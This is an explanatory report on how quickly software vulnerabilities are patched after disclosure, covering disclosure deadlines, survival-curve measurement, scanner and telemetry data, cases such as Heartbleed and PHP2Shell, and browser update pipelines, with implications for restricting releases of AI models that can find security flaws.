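# How long software vulnerabilities persist after disclosure, and what that implies for releasing AI models that can hack

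## How a flaw is found, disclosed and fixed, and how patching speed is measured

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software or hardware that lets an attacker do something the owner did not permit, such as reading private files or taking control of a machine. Maintainers, the companies or volunteers who maintain a piece of software, remove vulnerabilities by publishing patches (also called fixes), which are changes to the code. A patch protects a device only once it is installed, and many devices run for weeks, months or years without patches that are already available. During that time, attackers write exploits, which are code or procedures that take advantage of a vulnerability, and use them against unpatched machines.

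AI models have made the length of this delay matter for AI policy. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 partners but withheld it from the public, saying that no company had safeguards strong enough to keep attackers from misusing such a model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within weeks the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities. Restricting a release in this way gives defenders time to repair their systems before attackers have an equally capable tool. How much time they need depends on how quickly maintainers write fixes and everyone else installs them.

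### From discovery to installation

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), an American body that helps researchers and software makers deal with newly found flaws, divides the process into six phases in its *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritization, remediation, public awareness, and deployment. The chain is slightly longer if writing a fix and publishing it are counted separately, and if the companies that build other people's code into their products are included.

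| Stage | Who acts | What a delay leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Researchers, the maintainer's own staff, AI models, attackers | Anyone else may find the flaw first |
| Verification | The finder, or a security firm working for the finder | A real flaw waits in a queue and the maintainer has not heard of it |
| Report | The finder or a coordinator such as CERT/CC | The maintainer cannot start work |
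| Fix written | The maintainer | The maintainer knows, but users have no patch |
| Fix published | The maintainer | A finished patch protects nobody |
| Fix adopted downstream | Makers of products that contain the software | Attackers can study the fix before users can install it |
| Fix installed | Device owners, company IT staff, automatic updaters | Attackers can use a flaw that already has a cure |

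A flaw that Mythos Preview found in wolfSSL, a cryptography library, has gone through most of this chain. It would let an attacker forge the certificate that proves a website's identity, so that a fake bank site would look genuine. wolfSSL's developers have patched it, but the library is built into billions of devices, and most of their owners have never heard of it. The maker of a security camera, for example, has to add the corrected library to the camera's software, test the result and send it out, and then the camera's owner has to install the update.

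Verifying flaws takes considerable labour. Anthropic employs six outside security firms to reproduce its models' findings, judge their severity and write the reports. By November 2, 2026, the firms had reviewed 6,376 of 37,966 candidate flaws, according to the company's disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic had sent maintainers 5,087 reports, more than half of them without outside review, and knew of released fixes for 629. It labels these "patched upstream" and cautions that many users may not have the patches yet.

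"Upstream" usually means the original source of a piece of code, and "downstream" means the products that incorporate it. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for vulnerabilities in widely used software, uses "patch gap" for the time between the release of a fix and its installation by the user. Willis (2025), writing for the team, described an earlier delay, the "upstream patch gap", in which a supplier has a fix but the companies that ship products to users have not yet adopted it. Project Zero often encountered this delay in its work on chipsets and their driver software.

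These delays add up when software has many layers. *Out of Sight, Still at Risk* (2025) studied Maven, a large collection of Java packages that depend on one another, and found that the mean time from the introduction of a vulnerability to its resolution rose from 215 days at level 0 of the dependency chain to 2,075 days at level 10. Each layer took roughly the same time to produce a clean release, but the total grew because every layer had to wait for the one before it.

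### Deadlines, CVE numbers and the KEV catalogue

Most researchers who find a flaw follow coordinated disclosure, which means they tell the maintainer privately and publish after a fix or an agreed deadline. The deadline stops the maintainer from delaying a fix indefinitely. By long convention, it is 90 days. If the maintainer releases a patch sooner, the researcher publishes about 45 days after the patch, so that users have time to update first.

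Project Zero used to allow 90 days for a fix plus 30 days for people to install it. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) announced on November 13 that the team would publish details of a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a patch had appeared. The deadline will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Losing the extra 30 days matters as much as the shorter deadline. If a patch comes out on day 85, users now have five days to install it before the details are published, instead of about 30. Silvanovich argues that attackers with AI can work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, so the waiting period gave "a false sense of secrecy". The reduction is gradual because software makers warned that a sudden change would expose unfixed flaws, and that companies unable to meet the deadline might stop trying.

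Three days later Anthropic cut its own deadline from 90 days to 30 for flaws of high or critical severity and to 45 for the rest. The new deadlines apply to reports made from January 1, 2027. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) argues that 90 days made sense when a flaw could stay private for months, but that different models increasingly find the same flaw. The company will also publish full technical details 30 days after a patch instead of 45. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows a 14-day extension for a maintainer who is making progress, and sets a seven-day target for a flaw that attackers are already using.

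A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers use, or could use, before its maintainer knows of it or has a patch. An N-day is a publicly disclosed vulnerability that remains open on unpatched devices, where N is the number of days since disclosure. A zero-day can later become an N-day. Device owners can do little about a zero-day beyond general precautions such as keeping machines off the public internet. They can usually fix an N-day, and patching studies measure how quickly they do.

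Defenders use CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) numbers to make sure they are discussing the same flaw. An authorised body, often the software's own maker, assigns the number, and the non-profit MITRE Corporation publishes the record. Some flaws never get a CVE number. According to Anthropic's dashboard, some maintainers shipped a fix without any public advisory, and a study that starts from the CVE list will miss those cases.

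The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a much shorter list, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* gives three conditions for entry: the flaw has a CVE number, there is reliable evidence that attackers have used it, and owners have a clear action to take, such as installing an update. An attack on a decoy machine counts as use, but scanning for the flaw or publishing demonstration code does not. As of December 5, 2026, 0dayNews' *CISA KEV remediation deadlines* counted 1,814 entries with a patching deadline for federal agencies. Under a directive that CISA (2026) issued in June, how urgently those agencies must patch depends on four factors: whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether the machine is exposed, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and how much damage they could do afterwards.

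### Survival curves

Researchers describe patching with a survival curve, a tool from medical statistics that shows the share of patients in a trial still alive at each point in time. For patching, the curve shows the share of initially vulnerable systems that remain unpatched at each point after a chosen starting date. The half-life is the time until half of those systems have the patch.

Suppose a maintainer publishes a patch on day 0 for a flaw that affects 100 machines, and a researcher checks them on days 7, 30 and 90. On day 7, 30 machines have the patch and 70 do not. Before the next check, 10 of those 70 become unreachable, perhaps because someone switched them off or moved them behind a firewall. On day 30, 24 of the remaining 60 have the patch and 36 do not. Six of those 36 become unreachable before the last check. On day 90, 10 of the remaining 30 have the patch and 20 do not.

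The researcher now has to decide how to count the 16 missing machines. Counting them as patched puts the vulnerable share on day 90 at 20%, and counting them as vulnerable puts it at 36%. Leaving them out gives 20 out of 84, or 24%, which is too low because it ignores that all 16 were unpatched when last seen.

Statisticians call this problem censoring, and the usual remedy is the Kaplan–Meier estimator. At each check the researcher takes the vulnerable machines still in view, works out what share of them stayed unpatched, and multiplies the shares together:

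S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

Here n is the number of vulnerable machines under observation just before a check, and d is the number found patched at that check. In the example, 70/100 × 36/60 × 20/30 = 0.28, so an estimated 28% of machines are still unpatched at day 90. The curve falls below 50% at the day-30 check, so the recorded half-life is 30 days.

*Faults in Linux 2.6* (2014) used the same method to estimate how long bugs survive in the Linux kernel, the operating system's core, because some bugs predated the study and others were still there when it ended. The correction can be modest. In *Quantifying the Milestones of Cyber Vulnerabilities* (2022), Lidestri and Rowe found a median of 1,410 days between the release of flawed operating-system software and its patch when they counted only patched flaws, and 1,485 days when they included unpatched ones. The method also assumes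 that owners of machines that drop out of the data patch at the same pace as owners of those that remain. If neglected machines are the most likely to drop out, 28% is too low. If machines drop out because their owners are retiring them, those machines are no longer a danger and the true exposure is smaller.

Many companies instead report the mean time to fix, often calculated over closed cases only. In the example, the mean for the 64 machines known to have the patch is 29 days. Suppose another flaw affects the same 100 machines, and staff patch 30 of them on day 7, 10 on day 30, and the other 60 never. The mean falls by more than half, to 13 days, even though far more machines are still unpatched on day 90 than with the first flaw. Empirical Security's *Remediation Half‑Life* also criticizes the metric because a team can improve its mean by closing easy cases and leaving the hard ones.

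The median over closed cases has the same defect, and it has misled people about real data. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) cites figures from the security company Qualys in which the median time from detection to closure stayed at nine days while the number of KEV-linked cases grew by 78%. In related data from Verizon, organisations had fully fixed 26% of KEV vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% the year before. Teams closed the cases they got to about as quickly as before, but they got to a smaller share of all cases.

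### A simple formula, and the machines that never get a patch

For calculation it helps to have a formula for the curve. The simplest assumes that each day owners patch the same fraction, λ (lambda), of the machines still open. The share that remains vulnerable after t days is then

S(t) = e^(−λt)

and setting S(t) to one half gives a half-life of ln 2/λ, or about 0.69/λ. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) uses this curve with a half-life of about 100 days, drawn from earlier measurements. That corresponds to λ = 1/144 per day, so owners patch roughly 0.7% of the remaining machines daily. A quarter of the machines are still open after 200 days and a tenth after 332.

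The formula implies that every machine gets the patch eventually, which is false. Some manufacturers have stopped supporting a product, some owners have forgotten that they have it, and some devices cannot take an update at all. If p is the never-patched share, the part of the population that no patch reaches before the device is retired, the curve becomes

S(t) = p + (1 − p)e^(−λt)

It starts at 100% as before but levels off at p. The expression ln 2/λ now gives the half-life only for machines that do get patched, and the half-life of the whole population is longer. With λ kept at 1/144 per day:

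| Never-patched share | Half of all machines patched after | 90% of all machines patched after |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 days | 332 days |
| 5% | 108 days | 424 days |
| 15% | 128 days | never |

Changing p barely affects the half-life but greatly changes how long it takes to patch most machines. Attackers can therefore keep finding targets for much longer in one population than in another with a similar half-life.

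Real curves seldom follow either formula exactly. Most populations mix machines that update themselves with machines that need a technician, so the curve drops steeply and then flattens. In data from company scanners, the research firm Cyentia found a half-life about ten times as long for network appliances as for Microsoft systems. Cyentia's *Patching, Fast and Slow* argues for looking at the whole curve for this reason. The never-patched share, p, is hard to measure. A six-month study cannot distinguish a machine that will be patched in three years from one that never will, so short studies may overestimate p.

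### Three kinds of data

Researchers who run internet-wide scans send a request to every public address and record which addresses answer and, where possible, which software version is running there. They don't need permission to include a machine, so they reach systems that no security team monitors. They cannot reach machines behind a firewall or a home router, which include most laptops and phones. They also count addresses, which is an unreliable way to count machines.

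Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, ran such scans every day for a year, looking for copies of Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own hardware. They recorded 152,137 addresses but only about 13,000 on an average day, and 26.4% of the addresses appeared on only one day. For each of five vulnerabilities, between 0.43% and 2.90% of the addresses with a flawed version later had a fixed one. The population still became safer over the year, mainly because old addresses disappeared and new ones arrived with different versions. Someone who had scanned only twice, a year apart, could easily have mistaken that turnover for patching. Survival curves also leave out new arrivals. A machine set up today with last year's software adds to the exposure, but the curve omits it because it was not in the population on day 0.

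Fake servers that security researchers set up to attract attackers also distort scans if they are counted as real. *Is That Really My X-Ray?* (2026) had to allow for these decoys when measuring exposed servers that store medical images. Dropout was also severe, with only one of five identifiable hospitals still reachable in the third scan. That hospital was running a badly vulnerable software version.

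Infrequent scans also limit how precisely patching speed can be measured. *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026) checked 129 organisations in March 2026 and 123 of them again in November. Of the 79 serious findings it could compare, 42 were gone by the second scan. Those fixes could have happened at any time in the eight months between scans, so the half-life might be two weeks or seven months.

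Version numbers don't reliably show whether software is patched, even when a scanner reads them correctly. *X.js* (2026), which presents a benchmark for Node.js packages (building blocks for web software), reports 94 public advisories for which a known exploit still worked against the version listed as fixed. Sometimes the advisory named the wrong version, but in two packages, each with more than half a million downloads a week, even the newest release was vulnerable. Anyone relying on the advisories would count these vulnerable versions as patched. The opposite error occurs when Linux distributions copy a fix into an older version without changing its main version number, which makes a patched machine look vulnerable.

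Scanners inside companies can log in to a machine, list its software and follow it over time, and they can reach machines that outside scans cannot. Their data cover only organisations that pay for scanning, which probably patch better than others, and only the machines those organisations know they own. The results also depend a good deal on how the data are analysed. Empirical Security and Cyentia both draw on the same series of reports, but Empirical Security gives an overall half-life of 159 days and Cyentia about a month. Part of the difference may be that Cyentia's curve covers only active machines.

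Telemetry consists of reports that devices send automatically to a software maker or security company. It can cover millions of machines and show the day a patch was installed on each. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (2025) describes research that tracked patching on 8.4 million computers over five years. Telemetry misses devices that rarely go online, devices whose owners have switched reporting off, and products with no reporting function, including many old routers and industrial controllers. Since these machines often go longest without patches, telemetry probably understates the share of machines that remain unpatched long after a fix is released.

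### When the clock starts

Measured patching time also depends heavily on the starting date. In a hypothetical case, a developer puts the fix for a flaw into a project's public source code on April 10, and the maintainer releases the patch and an advisory on April 20. A company's scanner flags the flaw on a server on May 4, CISA adds it to the KEV catalogue on May 18, and an administrator installs the patch on June 1. The patching time is 42 days from disclosure, 28 from detection and 14 from the KEV listing, but an attacker who spotted the fix in the source code on April 10 would have had 52 days to exploit the flaw.

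Lidestri and Rowe timed software makers rather than users and found a much wider spread. The median time from the release of the flawed software to the patch was 1,410 days. The median time from public disclosure to the patch was minus one day, because makers usually had a patch ready by the time the flaw became public. Only about 36% of patches came after disclosure, and their median delay was 18 days and their mean delay 57.

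A company judging its own staff would naturally measure patching time from detection, because staff cannot fix a flaw they have not seen. But this makes companies that scan rarely look faster than they are, since the days before the scan do not count. Measuring from the date of a KEV listing introduces two selection effects. Attackers already use the listed flaws, so owners may hurry to patch them. But if a study counts only machines still vulnerable on the listing date, it excludes owners who patched promptly, and the rest will look slow.

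For decisions about releasing AI models, patching time should be measured from when an attacker could first exploit the flaw. Silvanovich considers it reasonable, though imperfect, to assume that attackers now need zero days to turn a patch into an exploit. On that view, the count should begin no later than the day the fix becomes public. Figures that begin at detection or at a KEV listing leave out some of the time an attacker had to act. Even the day the fix becomes public is too late a starting point if the attacker has a model that can find the flaw without seeing the patch.

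## How fast servers and company computers are patched

### Heartbleed, Debian's weak keys and five years of desktop software

One of the best-known records of how fast servers are patched is for Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL disclosed on April 7, 2014. Many websites use OpenSSL to encrypt their traffic, and the flaw let anyone on the internet read pieces of a server's memory, which could include passwords and the private key that proves the site's identity. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric et al., 2014) estimated that 24% to 55% of the HTTPS sites among the million most popular websites were vulnerable at first. The range is wide because the researchers' regular scans began two days after disclosure, so they had to infer the starting share from the server software in use. The first of these scans found 11% of the sites vulnerable, and about 60 days after disclosure 3.1% still were.

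Dividing these figures by the starting share gives a rough survival curve. Of the sites that were vulnerable on the first day, between 20% and 46% were still vulnerable after two days, and between 6% and 13% after two months. The half-life was therefore less than two days, but patching almost stopped after the first two weeks. Patching also didn't fully fix the problem, because an attacker might already have copied a site's private key. Only about 10% of the sites that were still vulnerable on day 2 replaced their certificates over the following month, and 14% of those that did reused the old key.

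After the Debian bug was disclosed in 2008, the number of vulnerable servers did not drop steeply at first. Two years earlier, a maintainer of Debian, a widely used version of Linux, had removed code that supplied OpenSSL with randomness. Affected machines then generated keys from a set small enough for an attacker to list. In *When Private Keys Are Public*, Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues (2009) checked more than 50,000 encrypted web servers every day and found 751 with weak keys. Of the servers that had a weak key four days after disclosure, 30% still had one almost six months later. The patch only stopped machines from making new weak keys. Administrators also had to generate a new key and get a new certificate, and some certificate authorities kept approving weak keys long after the announcement.

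Both studies observed web servers from outside. *The Attack of the Clones* (Nappa, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) instead used reports from Symantec's security software on 8.4 million Windows computers. It tracked 1,593 vulnerabilities over five years in ten common programs, including browsers, document readers and media players. The files on each machine showed which version of a program was installed, and therefore when a fixed version replaced a flawed one.

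The typical flaw took 45 days to disappear from half of the vulnerable computers, or 18 days on computers belonging to security analysts. When an exploit came out, the median share of machines with the patch was at most 14%, and only 28% of the patches reached 95% of vulnerable machines during the study. Shared code caused some of the delay. Eighty of the flaws were in code that two programs shared, and the two patches came out up to 118 days apart, so a user could update one program and remain open to attack through the other. Many of these programs now update themselves, so the 45-day figure is a poor guide to how quickly browsers are patched in 2026.

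### A billion records from company scanners

The largest recent dataset comes from the security company Qualys, whose customers scan their own machines. Its report *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) draws on 1.01 billion records from more than 10,000 organisations. Each record describes one instance, meaning one flaw from the KEV catalogue on one machine, so a flaw on 400 laptops produces 400 instances. The records cover four years, each running from November to October to match the cycle of Verizon's annual Data Breach Investigations Report.

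The curve starts on the day CISA adds a flaw to the KEV catalogue. Qualys counts instances that a company fixed before the listing as patched on day 0, so the curve still includes the fastest patchers.

| Still open | 2021–22 | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 7 | 61.5% | 70.7% | 60.0% | 68.1% |
| Day 28 | 44.6% | 34.8% | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Day 91 | 32.4% | 19.4% | 14.6% | 20.6% |
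| Day 182 | 25.8% | 11.7% | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| Day 364 | 18.0% | 7.3% | 5.1% | 9.0% |
| All instances | 68.7 million | 120.8 million | 295.8 million | 527.3 million |

The first year is unusual because CISA had just launched the catalogue. Patching then improved until 2023–24 and got worse in 2024–25. Interpolating between day 7 and day 28 gives a half-life of about 17 days for the latest year. The share still open took far longer to fall below 10%, and was still 9.7% at day 280. A year earlier, it fell below 10% within six months.

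Verizon's 2026 report, which recorded the fall from 38% to 26% in the share of KEV flaws fully fixed, also found that the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. The 26% figure and Qualys's records, in which companies eventually closed 91% of instances, can both be true because a fix isn't full if even one server is missed. If a company has 14 affected machines and each has a 91% chance of getting the patch, all 14 will get it only about 27% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because in practice neglected machines cluster in certain companies.

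Qualys attributes the bad year to the number of new instances, which staff could not keep up with even though the median time to close one stayed at nine days. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, reports that Verizon's team compared this to a treadmill picking up speed. At day 28, companies had 184 million open instances, up from 31 million three years earlier, although the share still open was lower. Some of the growth reflects more scanning and a longer catalogue, but Qualys says the number of organisations grew only modestly, so most of them had more to fix.

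Companies' patching may have slowed less than the KEV figures suggest. Qualys also measured from the date a scanner first found the flaw on a machine. By that measure, 60.2% of instances were still open after a week in 2024–25, up from 58.3% the year before. Measured from the date CISA added the flaw to its KEV list, the share rose from 60.0% to 68.1%. Companies were therefore nearly as quick as before once they knew they had the flaw, and most of the slowdown came earlier. They had fixed 12.1% of instances before CISA listed the flaw, down from 16.6%. If CISA also listed flaws sooner after disclosure than it used to, the KEV figures would look worse even if no one patched more slowly.

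The long tail also calls for caution. In the latest year, the open share fell only from 9.7% to 9.0% between day 280 and day 364, and Qualys concludes that companies have effectively stopped working on the remaining 47 million instances. But the curve may be flat partly because the records end too early. Qualys counted 47.3 million instances open at day 364 and 47.1 million open when its records ended, so it saw almost none close after the first year. For the previous year, the figures were 15.1 million and 10.7 million. The much smaller drop in the latest year suggests that Qualys had not yet watched many of those instances for a full year. An instance last seen open on day 120 may well have been patched by day 364. Qualys acknowledges the short observation times but thinks they make the tail look slightly better than it is. If it counted such instances as still open, they would make the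 tail look worse than it is.

According to Abbasi, Verizon's team also suggested that the data might be a first measurement of a "speed of light", or maximum speed, for patching that depends on human decisions. In all four years, between 58% and 63% of instances were still open a week after detection, regardless of what companies had spent on tools in the meantime. People can move much faster when a single flaw has everyone's attention. With Heartbleed, more than half of the vulnerable popular sites had the fix within two days. Any limit in the Qualys data is therefore probably on how many flaws staff can handle at once, which matters more as AI models find more of them.

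### Laptops and servers

Company laptops and desktops usually get patches sooner than servers. Qualys examined 52 heavily attacked flaws for which it knew the date of the first attack, a selection that probably favours famous flaws. For software on employees' computers, the median time to fix an instance of a flaw was consistently under 14 days. The median was 116 days for a flaw in Veeam's backup software and 125 days for one in WebLogic, an Oracle product that runs business applications. Companies have tools that update laptops automatically, while server patches often have to wait for scheduled downtime.

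The average times are longer still. The median time to close Spring4Shell, a flaw in a framework for building Java web applications, was 49 days, but the slowest closures raised the mean to 266 days.

Even on office computers, some flaws last well beyond two weeks. Follina was a flaw in a Windows support tool that an attacker could trigger with a Word document. The average affected organisation had about 400 vulnerable machines, of which 79% were still vulnerable 7 days after disclosure and 57% after 14 days. After a year, about 15 machines remained, or roughly 4%. A year after the disclosure of a 2023 flaw in WinRAR, a file-compression program, about 15% of vulnerable systems still lacked the patch. Staff who apply Microsoft's monthly updates to every laptop can easily overlook a small utility that an employee installed years ago.

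### Why medians of 9, 43, 87 and 159 days can all be right

In October 2026, the credit-rating company Moody's published figures showing much slower patching. It used data from Bitsight, which rates organisations' security largely from what it can observe over the internet. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the median time to patch was 87 days for flaws known to be under attack and 107 days for the rest. Evidence of real attacks therefore sped up patching by only about three weeks. The data date from February 2026 and cover flaws disclosed over the previous two years, so they mostly predate the surge in AI-found vulnerabilities. Moody's cautions that patching times may have changed since.

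Empirical Security gives the longest half-life, 159 days. The figure comes from the second volume of *Prioritization to Prediction*, a series of industry reports, and is based on more than 3 billion findings at over 500 firms. That volume appeared in 2019, so the figure is weak evidence of whether patching is faster or slower today.

These figures differ so much mainly because they measure different things.

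| Median | What it measures | What makes it short or long |
|---|---|---|
| 9 days | Time from a scanner first finding an exploited flaw on a machine to its closure | Ignores the time before the scan and every instance still open |
| 43 days | Time for an organisation to fix an exploited flaw fully | The slowest machine sets the time |
| 87 days | Time from disclosure of an exploited flaw to its patch | Starts early and includes organisations that may do no scanning of their own |
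| 159 days | Time until firms have fixed half of all the flaws they have found | Includes minor flaws that nobody is in a hurry to fix |

A company can report very different patching speeds for the same events. Suppose it has 11 machines with a flaw that became public on day 0, and its scanner finds the flaw on day 30. Staff patch nine machines, on days 33, 34, 35, 37, 39, 44, 52, 75 and 120, and never patch the other two. The median time to patch is nine days if the company counts from detection and includes only the patched machines, but 44 days if it counts from disclosure and includes all 11. A count of fully fixed flaws would exclude this one because two machines are still unpatched.

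By the same reasoning, if organisations fully fixed only 26% of KEV flaws, Verizon's 43-day median presumably covers only those flaws, because the other 74% had no completion date to include.

The 87-day figure is the most useful of the four for judging how long attackers have, because it is counted from disclosure. The nine-day figure is the least useful. Qualys's survival curve is better because it includes instances that are still open, but its 17-day half-life leaves out the time between disclosure and the KEV listing.

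Most of the current figures come from companies that sell security products or services. Qualys sells scanning and automated patching, and its report recommends its own products. Tenable sells software that finds and ranks weaknesses, and its *key findings from the verizon dbir 2026* (2026) reports that it also supplied Verizon with patching data. Empirical Security offers to measure a customer's half-life, Bitsight sells security ratings, and Verizon sells security services. All of them benefit if customers believe that their current methods cannot keep up. This gives more reason to distrust their explanations than their counts. The university researchers who studied Heartbleed and the Debian keys sold no patching products, and they also found long tails.

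### PHP2Shell: an emergency in October 2026

The medians above mostly describe ordinary patching, when administrators have many different flaws to fix. In October 2026, the owners of a large part of the web all had to patch PHP, a programming language that runs on about 70% of websites, at the same time. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) recounts that researchers had found several bugs in PHP in 2024, but nobody fixed them because nobody could turn them into an attack. In 2026, a team at the security company Calif built working exploits with help from AI and reported them to the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language. The two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in.

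On October 20 the PHP security team announced that patches would come out the next day at 14:00 UTC, according to VirusTotal (2026). The notice gave administrators time to prepare, but details of the flaws and a demonstration exploit leaked the same day. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) reports that the company released a web firewall rule based on the leaked details at 10:13 UTC on October 21. The rule blocked the first attempted attack 24 minutes later and had blocked 18 addresses by the time PHP published its patches.

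Amazon found an earlier attempt, from October 17, in the records of its decoy servers (listed among early reports in Tsai 2026, *PHP2Shell*). That was four days before the patches (Arghire 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). Either the details had leaked before October 20 or the attacker had found the flaw independently. CISA added both flaws to the KEV catalogue on October 26, so a study that counts from the listing would leave out the first nine days of known attacks.

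Until the patches came out, site owners could accept the risk, try a temporary workaround or go offline. Some put their sites into maintenance mode, and Censys' *PHP2Shell* describes government agencies across Europe taking websites down as a precaution. Other owners switched off certain kinds of file upload. Tsai quotes a PHP developer, Gina Peter Banyard, warning that only upgrading would remove the flaws.

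It is much less clear how quickly sites installed the patches. PHP released them only for versions 8.2 to 8.5, but *PHP2Shell CVE-2026-109618 CVE-2026-109619* (Cran, 2026) found that about three in four PHP services that disclose their version were running 8.1 or older. Their owners had to either upgrade PHP, which can break an old website, or hope that their hosting company or Linux distributor had prepared its own fix.

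Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* follows the upgrades by recording the version each service reports and the day a scan first detects a fixed one. This method misses some patched machines. As the blogger sonic0002 (2026) explains in *PHP2Shell*, a fully patched server running Ubuntu 24.04, a common version of Linux, still reports an old release number, PHP 8.3.6. Administrators can also mistake a vulnerable server for a patched one. If they install the patch but do not restart PHP, the old code keeps running in memory while the files on disk look up to date.

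The attacks that followed were numerous but mostly crude. CrowdSec counted 1,187 attacking addresses in the first five days, and half of them sent a single request. On October 22 a group of machines, most of which had attacked an earlier web flaw called React2Shell, switched to PHP2Shell for about five hours and then stopped. After that about 130 new addresses appeared each day, and attacks did not surge again. By contrast, the number of addresses attacking React2Shell had grown 27-fold between its second and sixth days.

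SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes 35 takeovers of decoy servers that Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity had set up in a configuration that made the attack easier. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) reports two more on October 28, both from the same address. As of October 26, nobody had publicly confirmed a break-in at a real organisation. Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, had linked an attack on a European government agency to PHP2Shell but withdrew the link two days later because it could not confirm how the attackers got in.

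At the end of the month, Whittaker concluded that the web had "largely averted" a wave of mass hacks. In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. Fast patching may have helped prevent the hacks, but the main reason was probably the poor quality of the exploits. CrowdSec knew of no public exploit that worked reliably against PHP's default settings, and very few of the hundreds of supposed exploits posted online were genuine.

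The security firm Trail of Bits has built a reliable exploit, which remains private. Its chief executive, Dan Guido, called it "production-grade", according to SC Media UK, meaning that it works against ordinary server configurations under load and gives the attacker full control of the machine. If criminals build or obtain something similar, servers still running PHP 8.1 or older will be the easiest targets, and many of their owners have no official patch to install.

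## How fast phones, browsers and other self-updating software are patched

A website owner has to notice that PHP needs a patch and then install it, but most phones, browsers and office laptops install updates automatically, and the owner only has to allow a restart. The software maker decides when the update goes out and how many devices get it at once. Automatic updates have made patching much faster on some devices, but they don't help phones whose manufacturers no longer produce updates.

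### How an automatic update travels

Software makers usually release a tested update to a small share of users first, in what is called a staged rollout, so that a faulty version does not break every machine at once. Google (2026) sent version 148 of its Chrome browser to "a small percentage of users" on Windows and Mac before the general release. Updates with serious security fixes also go out gradually. In autumn 2026 Google announced a Chrome update with ten security fixes, one of them critical, that would roll out "over the coming days/weeks".

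Each device downloads the update in the background, but the old code keeps running until the program restarts, which the user can put off for days. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) says that it takes one to two days to assess, fix, test and release a Chrome patch, and that the wait for a restart can add considerably to the risk.

Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for updating office computers, shows how much the restart matters. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) reports that Autopatch typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of an organisation's enrolled devices and forces a restart on day 11. The share still vulnerable should therefore fall below 10% within about two weeks, compared with about nine months in Qualys's latest records of exploited flaws. This comparison somewhat overstates Autopatch's advantage, because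 its figures are a schedule rather than measurements of how many devices remain vulnerable over time, and a laptop that is switched off will miss both dates.

Companies can also choose a slower timetable. In an example from Microsoft's *Windows quality updates*, an organisation delays each patch by five days and then sets a two-day deadline for installing it. Microsoft adds five days for devices to report back, so its target for that organisation is 12 days after the monthly release.

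A newer kind of Windows update, the hotpatch, takes effect without a restart. Tulip (2026), in *Securing devices faster with hotpatch updates on by default*, explains that companies typically allow three to five days after installation before they force a restart. Four companies with 30,000 to 70,000 devices each told Microsoft that hotpatching had halved the time to patch 90% of their machines, with no change in policy. Waiting for restarts had therefore taken up about half of the original time. Microsoft chose the four companies and has an interest in promoting the service, but the result is consistent with the usual wait of three to five days.

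In May 2026, Microsoft turned on hotpatching, which installs updates without a restart, by default for eligible devices. Devices must still restart for updates in January, April, July and October, according to Microsoft's *Windows Autopatch is enabling hotpatch updates by default*. Google is developing a similar method for Chrome that would replace parts of the browser while it runs. Since version 150, Chrome on a Mac restarts itself if an update is waiting and the user has closed every window.

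### Fixes that are public before the update

Anyone can read the source code of Firefox and the open-source project behind Chrome, including new fixes as developers add them. An attacker can therefore study a fix before any user can install it.

Xiao and colleagues studied 18 patches shipped in February and March 2026 for Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages. The fixes appeared in the public code a median of 19 days before the release that contained them. A user who installs such a release three days after it comes out has typically been exposed for 22 days since the fix became public.

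Mozilla, which makes Firefox, hides the bug reports for longer, opening them to the public only after most users have received the update, according to its *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026). Xiao and colleagues found that an AI model could build working exploits from the code changes alone, so hiding the reports protects users less than it used to.

Mozilla has since sped up its releases. It used to publish a major version every four weeks and schedule one smaller "dot" release in between. In May, Meehan (2026) announced in *Weekly Firefox dot release schedule starting with Firefox 151* that Mozilla would publish a dot release in each of the three weeks between major versions, though it may skip one. In August, TechSpot reported that Mozilla would publish major versions every two weeks from September, as an experiment. Mozilla was apparently still following that schedule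 in the autumn, since Releasebot's *Firefox Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists version 159.0.1, with one security fix, on November 3, a week after version 159 would have been due on a two-week cycle.

These changes have probably shortened the 19-day gap, but how much is uncertain. The old schedule had a release about every two weeks, so a finished fix would have waited only about a week on average. Much of the 19 days must have come from something else, probably the time fixes spend in test versions of the browser. Developers can copy an important fix straight into the current release, but Meehan says the criteria for doing so have not changed. A fix that does not meet them still has to wait for the next major version.

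Chrome has the same problem. TweakTown's *Google gets serious about making its Chrome browser more secure* puts Chrome's average gap before version 77 at 35 days. Google then moved to security updates every two weeks, later every week, and by July 2026 was trying out two a week. With Chrome 153 in September, Google also began releasing major versions every two weeks instead of every four, according to its *Fresher features, faster fixes*.

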